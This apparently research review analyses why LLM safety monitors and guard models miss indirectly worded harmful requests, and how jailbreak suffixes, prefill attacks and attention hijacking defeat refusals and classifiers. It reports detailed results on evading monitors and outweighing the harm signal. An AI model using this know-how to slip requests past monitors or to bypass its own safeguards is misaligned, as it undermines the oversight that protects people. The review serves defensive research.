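Karne tested seven monitors on the same versions. Four were guard models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons over a written policy before giving a verdict. The other three used Gemma's activations: a linear probe at the last token of the request, an attention probe that weights all the tokens, and Latent Guard. Each monitor kept its own threshold, set at a 1% false positive rate, across the three levels.

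| Monitor | Indirect flagged | Direct flagged | Blunt flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% |

Every monitor flagged more as the wording became plainer, and for all seven the larger jump was from indirect to direct.

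The same table contains evidence that the monitors respond to meaning. The rewriting instructions prohibited explicit harm vocabulary in the indirect versions, yet even LlamaGuard3 flagged them 15 times as often as ordinary harmless prompts. Plain wording also isn't enough to get a prompt flagged. Of 2,000 other harmless prompts, Qwen3Guard flagged 1.4% in their original wording and 0.6% after an indirect rewrite. The sum above would give both results if harm and explicitness each had some weight.

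### Recall on the requests the model would answer

A monitor that flags a request adds little if the chat model would have refused it anyway. Karne therefore split recall by whether Gemma refused or answered each request. The table gives recall on the indirect versions, separately for the 307 that Gemma refused and the 340 that it answered. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them at a softer level. The last column counts how many of these a monitor missed at a level where Gemma answered.

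| Monitor | Recall, refused | Recall, answered | Missed out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

If Gemma and the monitors both respond to explicitness, this pattern would appear across levels, since softer wording makes Gemma more likely to answer and the monitors less likely to flag. This explains less of the gap within the indirect level, where requests are about equally explicit. The requests Gemma answers at that level may be milder than the ones it refuses. Karne checked this by splitting the requests into eight categories of harm. Averaged over the four guards, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Differences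 in severity between categories therefore do not explain the whole gap, though severity can also vary within a category.

Companies often require a request to get past more than one monitor. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests when either could raise a flag, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed only 116. When Karne tightened both thresholds to bring the pair back to 1%, it missed 163. No other pair did better under this rule, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 133.

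One possible reason is that the monitors miss the same requests. If the misses of monitors A and B were unrelated, the pair would miss

expected misses = 344 × (A's misses / 344) × (B's misses / 344)

with both counts taken at the tightened thresholds. For WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard this gives 149, and the pair missed 163. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more than expected, but never by more than about 13%. So most of the failure comes from the shared budget of false positives, which forces every monitor in the stack to become stricter. The small excess is no argument against a common dependence on explicitness, though. All 344 requests were softly worded when Gemma answered them, so each monitor's individual miss rate already includes most of that effect.

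### Whether an indirect request is a milder one

The main objection is that softer wording may make a request milder, in which case Gemma should answer more often and the monitors should flag less. To test this, Karne graded Gemma's answers against the original request instead of the softened version Gemma saw. Two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Two people also judged a sample of 200 answers without knowing that Gemma might have seen a different wording. One found usable help with the original request in all 198 answers they rated, and the other in 194 of 200. Gemma was therefore mostly giving the help that the original request asked for.

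That is a good reply to the claim that nothing harmful got through, but a weaker one to the claim that a lower score was unreasonable, because the levels differ in more than directness. The rewriting instructions allowed an indirect version to use a fictional frame or an innocent pretext. A blunt version could say that the act is illegal, name the victim or mention getting away with it. Such statements are evidence about the person asking. Suppose 5% of people who send the indirect version mean harm, compared with 60% of those who send the blunt version. A classifier that estimates the chance of bad intent should give the blunt version a higher score, even if the same answer would be equally dangerous in both cases.

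The direct versions help separate these effects because they contain neither a pretext nor stated malice. LlamaGuard3's flag rate rose by 62 points from the indirect to the direct versions, and by another 17 from the direct to the blunt ones. Qwen3Guard's rose by 49 and 10 points. Gemma's behaviour also changed between the indirect and direct versions, as it refused 284 of the 344 requests even in their direct versions. Stated malice therefore accounts for the smaller part of the change. Pretexts could account for much of the rest, and comparing indirect versions with and without a pretext would show how much.

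### Harm readings in the model and the guard

If explicitness is mixed into the representation of harm, the harm signal should fall when the same request is worded more softly. Karne measured this signal along the direction that Latent Guard uses, in units of the standard deviation (SD) among harmless prompts. Across the 344 requests, the harm signal in Gemma fell by an average of 3.8 SD between the blunt version and the softest one that Gemma answered. The refusal signal fell by 5.7 SD. Latent Guard's 1% threshold is at 2.1 SD, so a 3.8 SD fall in the harm signal can easily take a request from well above the threshold to below it.

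The average harm reading for answered requests was between 1.2 and 1.5 SD at every level, while refused requests averaged 3.1 SD when indirect and 4.9 SD when blunt. Gemma seems to answer when the reading is low, whatever wording made it low.

The guards show the same change. Qwen3Guard's internal harm reading of the 344 requests was 2.1 SD lower in the softer version, and LlamaGuard3's readings also rose with explicitness. But this one direction doesn't fully account for Qwen3Guard's verdict. A detector that used only the direction would have caught 13% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, while the guard caught 26%.

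A harm reading taken from a chat model could also fall for another reason: it might track the model's coming refusal, which softer wording makes less likely. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tried to tell the two apart on 15 open models. They took two models at a time and kept only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. They then measured how well each model's harm score predicted its own refusals on those prompts:

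Π = AUROC of A's score for A's refusals + AUROC of B's score for B's refusals − 1

If both scores depended on the text in the same way, they would rank the prompts identically. Since A refuses exactly the prompts that B answers, the two AUROCs would then add up to 1 (for example, 0.7 and 0.3) and Π would be 0. If each score followed its own model's decision, both AUROCs would be high and Π would be positive. For Latent Guard, the median Π was 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 at the last token before the reply. The model's own probability of opening with a refusal phrase had a Π of 0.45.

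Mishra and colleagues conclude that explicitness can explain readings at the end of the request, while readings just before the reply mostly track the decision to refuse. Latent Guard and the linear probe in Karne's main comparison use readings from the end of the request. The attention probe also covers the tokens after the request, so part of its gap between refused and answered requests may reflect Gemma's decision rather than explicitness.

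One harmless prompt illustrates the difference. It asked for synonyms and had been rewritten to include the word "murder". Llama 3 8B answered, and Latent Guard flagged the prompt only at the end of the request, presumably because of that word. Gemma 3 12B refused, and in that model Latent Guard flagged the prompt only at the point just before the reply.

The readings at the end of the request depend heavily on wording. Mishra and colleagues collected 2,248 prompts whose wording suggested the wrong label, such as harmful requests with a legitimate-sounding argument and harmless ones with an alarming word. With 2,000 training examples per class, Latent Guard ranked these prompts with a median AUROC of 0.65, while a classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 0.75. A linear probe on the same activations reached 0.81. On requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, the probe's AUROC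 was 0.11 higher than that of a similar classifier built on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning. The activations therefore contain some information about harm that persuasive wording doesn't remove, but Latent Guard's simple averages don't isolate it.

### Steering a guard towards bluntness

Readings can fall together with flag rates without causing them. Karne therefore changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly while leaving the text alone. At each of eight middle layers, the explicitness direction is the average difference between the blunt and indirect versions of a request, scaled to length 1. The intervention adds a multiple of it to the activations:

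new activation = old activation + α × s × direction

Here s is the average distance between the activations for the two versions of a request, and α is the strength of the push. The direction came from half of the requests. The test used the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered. Without a push, Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of these. The table shows how many it flagged after each push.

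| Strength α | Explicitness | Explicitness, harm component removed | Explicitness from harmless text | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Pushing the requests by half the average distance (α = 0.5) made the guard flag 91% of them. A full push moves a request further along the average direction than rewording typically does, because individual requests move in different directions. If one moves by (3, 4) and another by (3, −4), each covers a distance of 5, but the average shift is (3, 0). A full push would add (5, 0). Pushes at successive layers also accumulate in the residual stream. The harm reading gives a more realistic scale. The half push raised it by 2.4 SD, close to the 2.1 SD that separates the real versions, so the row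 for 0.5 is probably the fairest one to compare with actual rewording.

The random direction rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size makes the guard flag more. But it is a weak control, because a random direction is unlikely to line up with anything the guard uses. A direction for another property of style, such as formality, would be a stricter test.

To test whether explicitness works only by raising the measured harm reading, Karne subtracted the part of the explicitness direction that lies along the guard's harm direction and scaled the remainder back to full length. The half push then moved the harm reading by only 0.2 SD, but the flag rate still rose to 57%, an increase about half as large as the original. This shows that the verdict can change a lot while this reading hardly moves. It doesn't show that half of the original effect bypassed harm, because the rescaling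 strengthens whatever is left. For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the first number is harm, the remainder is (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling.

Blunt harmful requests may contain more harmful content than indirect ones, and the direction might carry that content. So Karne also computed the direction from 450 harmless chat prompts, rewritten at the same three levels. A half push in this direction raised the flag rate to 70% and the harm reading by 2.5 SD, as much as the direction from harmful requests did. This is hard to explain unless the guard's harm direction partly measures plain wording. The result also bears on the objection about milder requests, since these prompts contained no harm that could become milder.

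Karne describes the steering result as consistent with the explicitness account, not as proof of it. The result comes from one guard and one kind of intervention, and subtracting a single direction can't rule out harm information elsewhere in the activations. Llorente-Saguer's measurements on four small chat models support this concern. Subtracting the harm direction found at the last token lowered the AUROC of last-token detectors by 0.19 to 0.40, but changed it by at most 0.02 for detectors that used the highest value anywhere in the prompt. Karne's harm direction also comes from the last token, while the push applies to every token, so the "harm component removed" condition may still have added harm that the reading doesn't register. Giving the same push to harmless requests would show whether plain wording is enough by itself to make the guard flag a request at that strength. If the guard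 didn't flag them, explicitness would have to be amplifying harm that was already there.

### Retraining a guard to ignore wording

If harm and explicitness are mixed in a guard, training might separate them. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on versions of 450 harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 in their indirect form. The fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, in a single pass over the data. Karne also included harmless prompts in the training data for every retrained guard, and set a new threshold for each to give a 1% false positive rate.

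The table gives recall on those 105 requests and on a separate test set of harmful prompts wrapped in persuasive arguments. The two false positive rates are for harmless prompts worded indirectly and for XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words. The hard negatives are 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones.

| Training data | Recall, indirect | Recall, persuasion | False positives, indirect | False positives, XSTest |
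|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests as first worded | 42% | 12% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| The same, with hard negatives | 4% | 0% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Harmful requests at three levels | 98% | 58% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless at three levels | 89% | 36% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, with hard negatives | 91% | 4% | about 2% | 8.3% |

Training on all three levels of the harmful requests nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Every indirect rewrite in that training data was harmful, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. The persuasion prompts are also indirect, so part of the guard's 58% recall on them probably comes from this shortcut.

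Adding harmless requests at the same three levels to the training data removed most of the false positives. The rate on indirect prompts fell to 1.1%, and recall on indirect harmful requests was still 89%. LlamaGuard3 showed a more extreme version of the same pattern. Training on the harmful levels alone raised its recall from 5% to 99%, but also raised its false positives on indirect harmless prompts to 38%. Training on both harmful and harmless requests at these levels gave 91% recall and 1.3% false positives.

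Adding hard negatives, the usual remedy for a guard that flags too much, barely reduced false positives on XSTest and cut recall on persuasion prompts from 36% to 4%. The OR-Bench prompts used as hard negatives are indirect, close to harmful subjects and always labelled safe, and persuasive attacks have much the same style. Without the three levels to counter the association between this style and the safe label, the guard missed nearly every indirect harmful request.

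Karne concludes from these results that a style of wording becomes a shortcut when it appears under only one label. This also fits the refusals in WildGuard's training data, none of which had a harmful label. Alarming words became a shortcut too. Every retrained guard in the table flagged far more of XSTest than the original did, because the harmful training requests contained such words and the ordinary harmless ones didn't. Karne then added harmless requests with alarming words, again at three levels, and penalized changes from the guard's original scores on harmless text. False positives on XSTest fell from 9.4% to 4.8%, but recall on persuasion prompts also fell, from 36% to 23%.

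In another version, all of the harmless training requests contained alarming words. The guard then flagged almost none of XSTest but gave 7 to 11% of ordinary chat prompts a score near the maximum. Presumably it had learned to treat the absence of such words as a sign of harm.

Pinneri and Louizos's training shows that a guard can become more consistent but less accurate. They needed one target score for all the paraphrases of a reply. When they used the average, label changes became rare, but the guards drifted towards labelling everything safe, and accuracy on a separate test fell by about 1% of its original value. A target that took account of lopsided scores within a set of paraphrases left more label changes in some groups of replies but raised accuracy by 2 to 3% of its original value, or between one and two percentage points on average. A guard that labelled every text safe would be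 perfectly consistent, so training a guard to ignore wording also requires labels, or some other signal, that separate harmful from harmless text.

The retrained guards give some evidence that harm is separable from wording. After light training on a few thousand examples, the guard could distinguish indirect harmful requests from indirect harmless ones, so its activations probably contained most of the necessary information before training. Before training, the indirect requests that Gemma refused had internal harm readings 0.72 SD higher than those it answered. After training with levels on both sides, the gap was 0.12 SD, though many of these requests had been in the training data. But the harmful requests came from safety test sets and the harmless ones from everyday chats, so the two groups differ in subject, and the guard may have learned to give less weight to directness and more to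 topic.

### Topic and single words

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) suggests that topic, or something close to it, has a large influence on refusals. Its 2,390 prompts are real requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer networks against professional attackers. Although all the prompts served a legitimate purpose, three chat models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

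Single words visibly affected refusals. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing one of 11 attack-related terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. But these rates imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained such a term, and that those prompts account for roughly one in eight refusals.

Campbell and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused. A classifier that used sentence embeddings of the prompts had an AUROC of 0.827, while one that used only attack-related terms and claims of authorization reached 0.572. Refused prompts also lay close together, with refusals making up 32.7% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 12.3% of the neighbours of other prompts. The researchers conclude that refusals depend on how close a prompt is in meaning to harmful content and that a simple keyword check can't explain them.

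The comparison favours embeddings somewhat. An embedding has hundreds of numbers that can also capture tone and individual words, while the keyword features only record whether a term is present. A feature that is absent from 95% of prompts can't raise the AUC much. "Topic" is a loose name for what the embeddings capture. The type of task alone, such as malware analysis or firewall configuration, predicted refusals no better than keywords did (0.569), although the researchers assigned these types by matching patterns in the text. They also used pattern matching to detect refusals, which agreed with human judgment on 80% of a sample of 200 replies. The evidence against refusals depending on a short list of trigger words is good, but it doesn't show which aspects of meaning matter.

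The models refused more often when prompts mentioned the defensive purpose. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned a defending team, the competition or permission, and 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues had these mentions removed, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. False claims of permission are common in jailbreaks, so such claims may be another style that appeared mostly under one label and that the models learned to associate with attacks.

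A more direct test compares harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used language models to help write 70 such pairs, with both requests in a similar form. Simple probes on five models, trained to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions, scored the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of the pairs. A classifier based on word counts did so in only 59%, so the probes were responding to more than vocabulary. But at thresholds meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests, the probes also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. They flagged at most 1.2% of the requests in XSTest, which use alarming words about innocent subjects.

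The scores therefore reflected what the person was asking for, but a dangerous subject usually raised both requests in a pair above the threshold. This could happen because the probes' training data contained harmful requests and everyday instructions but hardly any legitimate requests about dangerous subjects, so the subject predicted the label. When Schwarz trained new classifiers on the pairs, using activations from three of the models, the AUROC on held-out pairs was at least 0.98. Classifiers trained the same way on only the text reached 0.865 to 0.955 on this and three other sets of pairs, so much of the difference could be detected from the wording alone.

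## Whether triggers erase the harm signal or outweigh it

Rewording a request can change its tone and sometimes its aim, so a lower harm score after rewording always has more than one explanation. Adversarial suffixes avoid this problem because they leave the wording of the request unchanged. They are universal triggers, usually unreadable, found by a search procedure and added to the end of a prompt. If a chat model refuses the request alone but answers it with the suffix attached, the suffix must have interfered with some step between reading the request and deciding whether to answer.

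Two different failures would produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model refuses when this score is above 0:

score = harm signal − push towards answering − 2

A harmful request with a signal of 5 and no push scores 3, and the model refuses. A suffix could reduce the score to −1 either by lowering the signal to 1 or by leaving it at 5 and adding a push of 4. If the suffix lowers the signal, the representation of harm is fragile, and a monitor that relies on it fails along with the model. If the suffix adds a push, the representation is sound but the model turns it into the wrong verdict, so a probe on the harm signal could still catch the request.

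The three views of safety classifiers predict different effects of a trigger on the harm signal. If classifiers represent harm itself, the signal should remain when a nonsense trigger is added. If their representation of harm is mixed with wording, the signal may weaken when the trigger resembles text that accompanies harmless requests. If they rely on surface cues, there is no harm signal to erase, and the trigger adds enough cues for "safe" to outnumber the cues for "harmful".

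### The request's own activations

For chat models, part of the question has a definite answer. Their attention heads draw only on earlier tokens, so text placed after a request cannot affect the activations at the request's own tokens. Those activations are identical with and without the suffix. Whatever the model has computed about harm by the last word of the request is still there when the attack succeeds. (A monitor can't easily exploit this, because it doesn't know where the request ends and the suffix begins.)

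*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies the prefill attack, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply. On a small Qwen model, the attack reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 3%, and whether the model refused no longer distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones (AUROC 0.51). The harm signal at the last token of the prompt was strong, and the attack could not have changed it because the attacker's words come later. The model clearly had the signal and answered anyway. This result doesn't show whether suffixes erase the signal, because a suffix comes before the last token of the prompt and can change the activations there.

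That position matters because, as Zhao and colleagues found, refusal seems to form at the template tokens between the user's text and the reply. For suffixes, then, the question is whether information about harm gets from the request to those tokens. It could fail to arrive without anything having erased it. An attention head computes its weights from a score for each earlier token:

weight of token j = exp(score_j) / Σ over tokens k of exp(score_k)

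In a simplified example, the request, the suffix and the template are one token each. Without the suffix, a hypothetical attention head at the last template token gives the request a score of 2 and the template a score of 0, so the request's weight is 0.88. Adding a suffix with a score of 4 reduces that weight to 0.12. If the request holds 10 units of harm signal, the head delivers 8.8 units without the suffix and 1.2 with it. The signal is still intact at the request but mostly gone at the template, so whether it seems erased depends on where a researcher measures it.

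### Attention taken by the suffix

Early evidence for something like erasure came from Arditi and colleagues, who analysed one adversarial suffix on a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the activations stayed close to the refusal direction with the random suffix, but resembled those of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. The adversarial suffix also shrank the contributions of the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction, and those heads' attention moved from the instruction to the suffix.

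Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, investigated why some suffixes worked on many more unseen instructions than others. They studied the mechanism across many suffixes, all generated with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard search method.

The first experiments used knockout, which blocks attention from chosen tokens to other chosen tokens. Blocking the path from the suffix to the template tokens just before the reply made the attack break down. Other experiments used patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Copying what successful attacks had produced along this path into failed attempts could make those attempts succeed. The path is therefore necessary for the attack and often sufficient.

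Knockout usually sets the suffix's attention score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero and redistributes that weight among the remaining tokens. In the invented head, the request's weight returns to 0.88. Blocking the suffix therefore both removes its contribution and restores the request's share of attention, so if knockout works, we can't tell which change mattered. Keeping the weights fixed and deleting only the suffix's contribution would separate the two effects.

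To measure how far a suffix takes over, Ben-Tov and colleagues used a dominance score. The attention output at the last prompt position is a sum of contributions from all the tokens up to that point, and the dominance of a stretch of text is its share of that sum. Each contribution is a list of numbers, so one way to define the share is along the direction of the total:

dominance(T) = (c_T · c) / (c · c)

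Here c is the whole attention output, c_T is the part that comes from stretch T, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the request contributes (1, 2), the suffix (4, 0) and the template (1, 0). The total is (6, 2), so c · c is 40. The request's dominance is (6 + 4)/40 = 0.25, the suffix's is 24/40 = 0.60 and the template's is 6/40 = 0.15.

GCG suffixes were about 1.5 times as dominant as the other suffixes in the comparison, and the contribution of the harmful instruction shrank. Dominance also had a correlation of 0.55 with universality, the number of unseen harmful instructions a suffix works on. That correlation is substantial, but dominance accounts for only roughly 30% of the variance in universality. Some other property of a suffix might also raise both.

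Ben-Tov and colleagues' mitigation is better evidence of a causal role. They weakened the contributions responsible for the hijacking while the model was running, which at least halved the attack's success rate and only slightly reduced the model's performance on ordinary tasks. The attacks that still worked may have depended on something else, or the weakening may have been too mild. The researchers left open what the MLP blocks contribute.

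An attention sink is a token that receives disproportionate attention from later tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text or a punctuation mark. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* found that suffix tokens tend to become sinks, and that reducing their influence lowered attack success by up to 84%. The sinks also changed the residual stream along the refusal direction, lowering the refusal signal further from layer to layer. If that is right, a suffix both draws attention away from the request and pushes against refusal directly, so both terms in the simple score at the start of this section would change.

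### Why attention weights are not enough

Some of this evidence consists of attention weights, but a large weight on a token does not show that the model's output depends on it. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued this in *Attention is not Explanation*, using older text classifiers, which were recurrent networks with one attention layer. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words affected the prediction. For many texts, Jain and Wallace could also construct very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

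Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained model would produce attention weights constructed separately for each text. They trained adversarial models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention, and then gave each model's weights to a simpler model as a guide to which words mattered. The original weights helped the simpler model more than the adversarial ones did. On some of the datasets, however, a classifier with uniform attention did about as well as the normal one, so attention had little to explain there. Attention can therefore be informative, but researchers have to test that in each case.

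In a transformer, a large attention weight can have little influence for two reasons. The first is that a head multiplies each weight by a list of numbers called the token's value, so a large weight on a small value contributes little. In the dominance example, the template could have had half of the total weight with a value of (2, 0) and still have contributed only (1, 0). The dominance score accounts for this. The second is that later layers may cancel or ignore what a head adds, which the dominance score doesn't measure. Knockout and patching can detect this because they involve changing the path and checking whether the reply changes.

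In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found that when the trigger comes before the request, attention at most layers stays mainly on the request even though the attack works. The shift of attention may therefore be specific to triggers at the end of a prompt. A trigger placed first can also affect the activations at the request's own tokens, so the harm signal is no longer guaranteed to survive there.

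Patching can also be narrowed to single heads. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) uses a version called path patching to study a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. It starts from a run in which the model refuses, replaces one head's activation with the activation from a successful jailbreak, and keeps all the other components as they were. The size of the effect comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions over possible next tokens:

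KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ over tokens x of P(x) × log[ P(x) / Q(x) ]

Suppose the refusing model opens with a refusal 90% of the time and with an answer 10% of the time. Patching one head might change this to 50% and 50%, a divergence of 0.37. Patching another might change it to 88% and 12%, a divergence of 0.002, which means that head hardly matters. The analysis describes some heads that promote refusal and others that promote continuing the text. A jailbreak that shifts the balance towards continuing outweighs the safety heads without needing to suppress them.

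Yin and colleagues raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 0% to over 95% by changing the outputs of just eight attention heads, under 2% of those they analysed. Changing randomly chosen heads had no comparable effect. They point out that this holds whether or not MLP blocks take part in the decision to refuse. But a suffix may not stop refusals in the same way, and a signal that travels through attention heads can still originate elsewhere.

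### Early neurons in separate classifiers

In safety classifiers of a different design, the signal does seem to originate elsewhere. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traces GCG suffixes through four classifiers from the BERT family. BERT is an older type of transformer that processes a whole text at once and is often used to label text instead of replying to it.

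The study combines ordinary patching with attribution patching, a faster approximation. Instead of running the model again for every component, attribution patching estimates the effect from a slope:

estimated effect ≈ (activation with suffix − activation without) × slope of the output

If a neuron's activation rises from 1 to 3 and the harm score falls by 0.4 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect on the harm score is −0.8. The estimate is reliable only when that rate stays roughly constant between 1 and 3.

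In all four classifiers, the adversarial signal first forms in MLP neurons in the early layers, at the positions of the suffix tokens. It then spreads to the rest of the text through the attention keys at those positions. A key is a list of numbers. The match between one token's key and a second token's query is the attention score, which determines how much attention the second token gives the first. In the invented attention head, a change in the suffix's key could explain the suffix's score of 4.

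The neuron account and the attention account are therefore compatible. Attention hijacking describes how the signal spreads, and the early neurons would explain why the suffix tokens attract so much attention. Chat models may not have the same first stage, but it remains possible because Ben-Tov and colleagues leave a question about MLP blocks open.

The neurons also give a better idea of what the suffix contains. Independently optimized attacks converged on a small set of neurons that the researchers could interpret. Separate searches would have little reason to converge this way if suffixes worked only by putting the classifier into strange internal states. More likely, the classifier has learned to associate certain features with a label, and each search finds a string that activates them. The researchers describe these as non-robust features, like those Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs,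 and report that the shortcuts carry over to NemoGuard monitors roughly ten times as large.

This is good evidence that these classifiers rely on surface cues, but weaker evidence that they have no representation of harm, since they could have one and still use a shortcut. In BERT-type classifiers, every token can attend to every other token, so a suffix can change the activations at the request's own words. Chat models are protected from this because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. When the adversarial signal reaches the request's tokens in a BERT-type classifier, it could overwrite a harm signal or leave it in place and add to it. Measuring the harm direction at those tokens before and after the adversarial signal reaches them would show which happens.

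### Heads that an attack depends on

Another test for outweighing is to remove the component that an attack exploits. If the correct verdict returns, the evidence for it must have been elsewhere in the model during the attack. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tried this on toxic-comment classifiers. The attacks replaced words in one comment at a time, so they were not universal triggers.

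Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on two datasets. Jigsaw contains comments by people, and ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups. They set the output of each of a classifier's 144 attention heads to zero in turn, first on ordinary texts and then on texts for which an attack had succeeded. They call this activation patching, although they don't copy activations from another run. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from zeroing the head with the largest effect in each case.

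| Classifier | Lost on ordinary texts | Regained on attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 5.0 | 50.5 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 11.6 | 70.4 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 0.6 | 23.6 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.5 | 23.5 |

Accuracy on the attacked texts started at almost 0% because the researchers had selected the successful attacks. The result was stable, since heads chosen on half of the attacked texts did equally well on the other half, to within a percentage point.

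A gain of 70 points from removing one head out of 144 is weak evidence that the attack had merely outweighed the right answer, because the Jigsaw figures have a simpler explanation. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments that the researchers tried to attack were toxic. The attack succeeded on 5,026 comments for BERT and 2,415 for RoBERTa, so at least 88% and 76% of the successes were harmless comments that the classifier now called toxic. In both classifiers, the head with the largest effect on attacked texts was also the most important one for ordinary texts, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that it detects toxicity. Removing it makes the classifier call fewer comments toxic, and "not toxic" is the right answer for most of the successfully attacked comments. A classifier that never called anything toxic would have regained at least 88 points on the comments that fooled BERT and 76 on those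 that fooled RoBERTa.

The researchers' follow-up experiment also supports this. They removed two heads from RoBERTa and varied the share of toxic comments in the test. Accuracy on unattacked text fell by 1.7 points when 10% of the comments were toxic and by 36.9 points when 90% were. They report that the defence lowers accuracy by at most 0.6 points on Jigsaw, but only 7.9% of the comments in that test set were toxic.

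ToxiGen is a fairer test, but there too the gain could come from a shift towards one label. About 45% of the texts in RoBERTa's attacked set were toxic, and the head that mattered seems to favour the non-toxic label, so removing it would correct some of the toxic texts regardless of their content. Separate figures for toxic and harmless texts would settle this, because a shift towards one label could not explain a gain on both.

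Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tested Llama Guard 2, a predecessor of LlamaGuard3 with 1,024 heads. The ten heads that mattered most for ordinary texts were in layers 7 to 14. Four of the five that mattered most for attacked texts were in the first two layers, and the two top-ten lists had no head in common. Zeroing one early head regained 37.3 points, but they did not measure the effect on ordinary texts, so this gain may again be partly a shift between labels. The locations of the heads are more informative, because they suggest that the attack enters the guard well before the layers that do most of the ordinary classification. This resembles how the suffix signal enters the BERT-type classifiers, even though one attack swaps words and the other adds a string.

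### The concepts that suffixes activate

We can know where a signal is without knowing what it means. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) looked for the meaning using named directions, one for each of 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as genuinely pursuing a goal and exploiting the reward system. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of every pair, and the direction was the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of stories. Directions computed from two separate halves of the stories were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

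The researchers then ran a faster variant of GCG on harmful prompts and compared activations at the last token before the reply, with and without the suffix. Across the models, the largest shifts were towards the undesirable side of safety-related pairs: generating harmful content, gaming a preference model, pursuing proxy objectives and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling a request written in cipher, which is consistent with the prompt ending in an unreadable string.

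A shift towards "generating harmful content" suggests that the model still has some information that the content is harmful, because the shift would be surprising if the suffix simply made a harmful request look harmless to the model. But this direction contrasts stories about producing such content with stories about the opposite, which presumably includes declining to produce it. A drop in refusal could therefore produce the same shift without any separate signal for harm.

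Steering showed that these directions influence the outcome. Scherbakov and colleagues pushed activations away from the undesirable concepts by half the typical length of an activation. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which gives higher scores to replies that provide more harmful help.

| Model | No steering | Random direction | Away from the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
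| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

The score fell by 85% in Qwen and 41% in Llama, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed at or below 0.6%. In Qwen, a random push of the same size lowered the score by 28%, perhaps because an optimized suffix depends on precise activations that any large disturbance disrupts. The rest of the drop is specific to the chosen directions.

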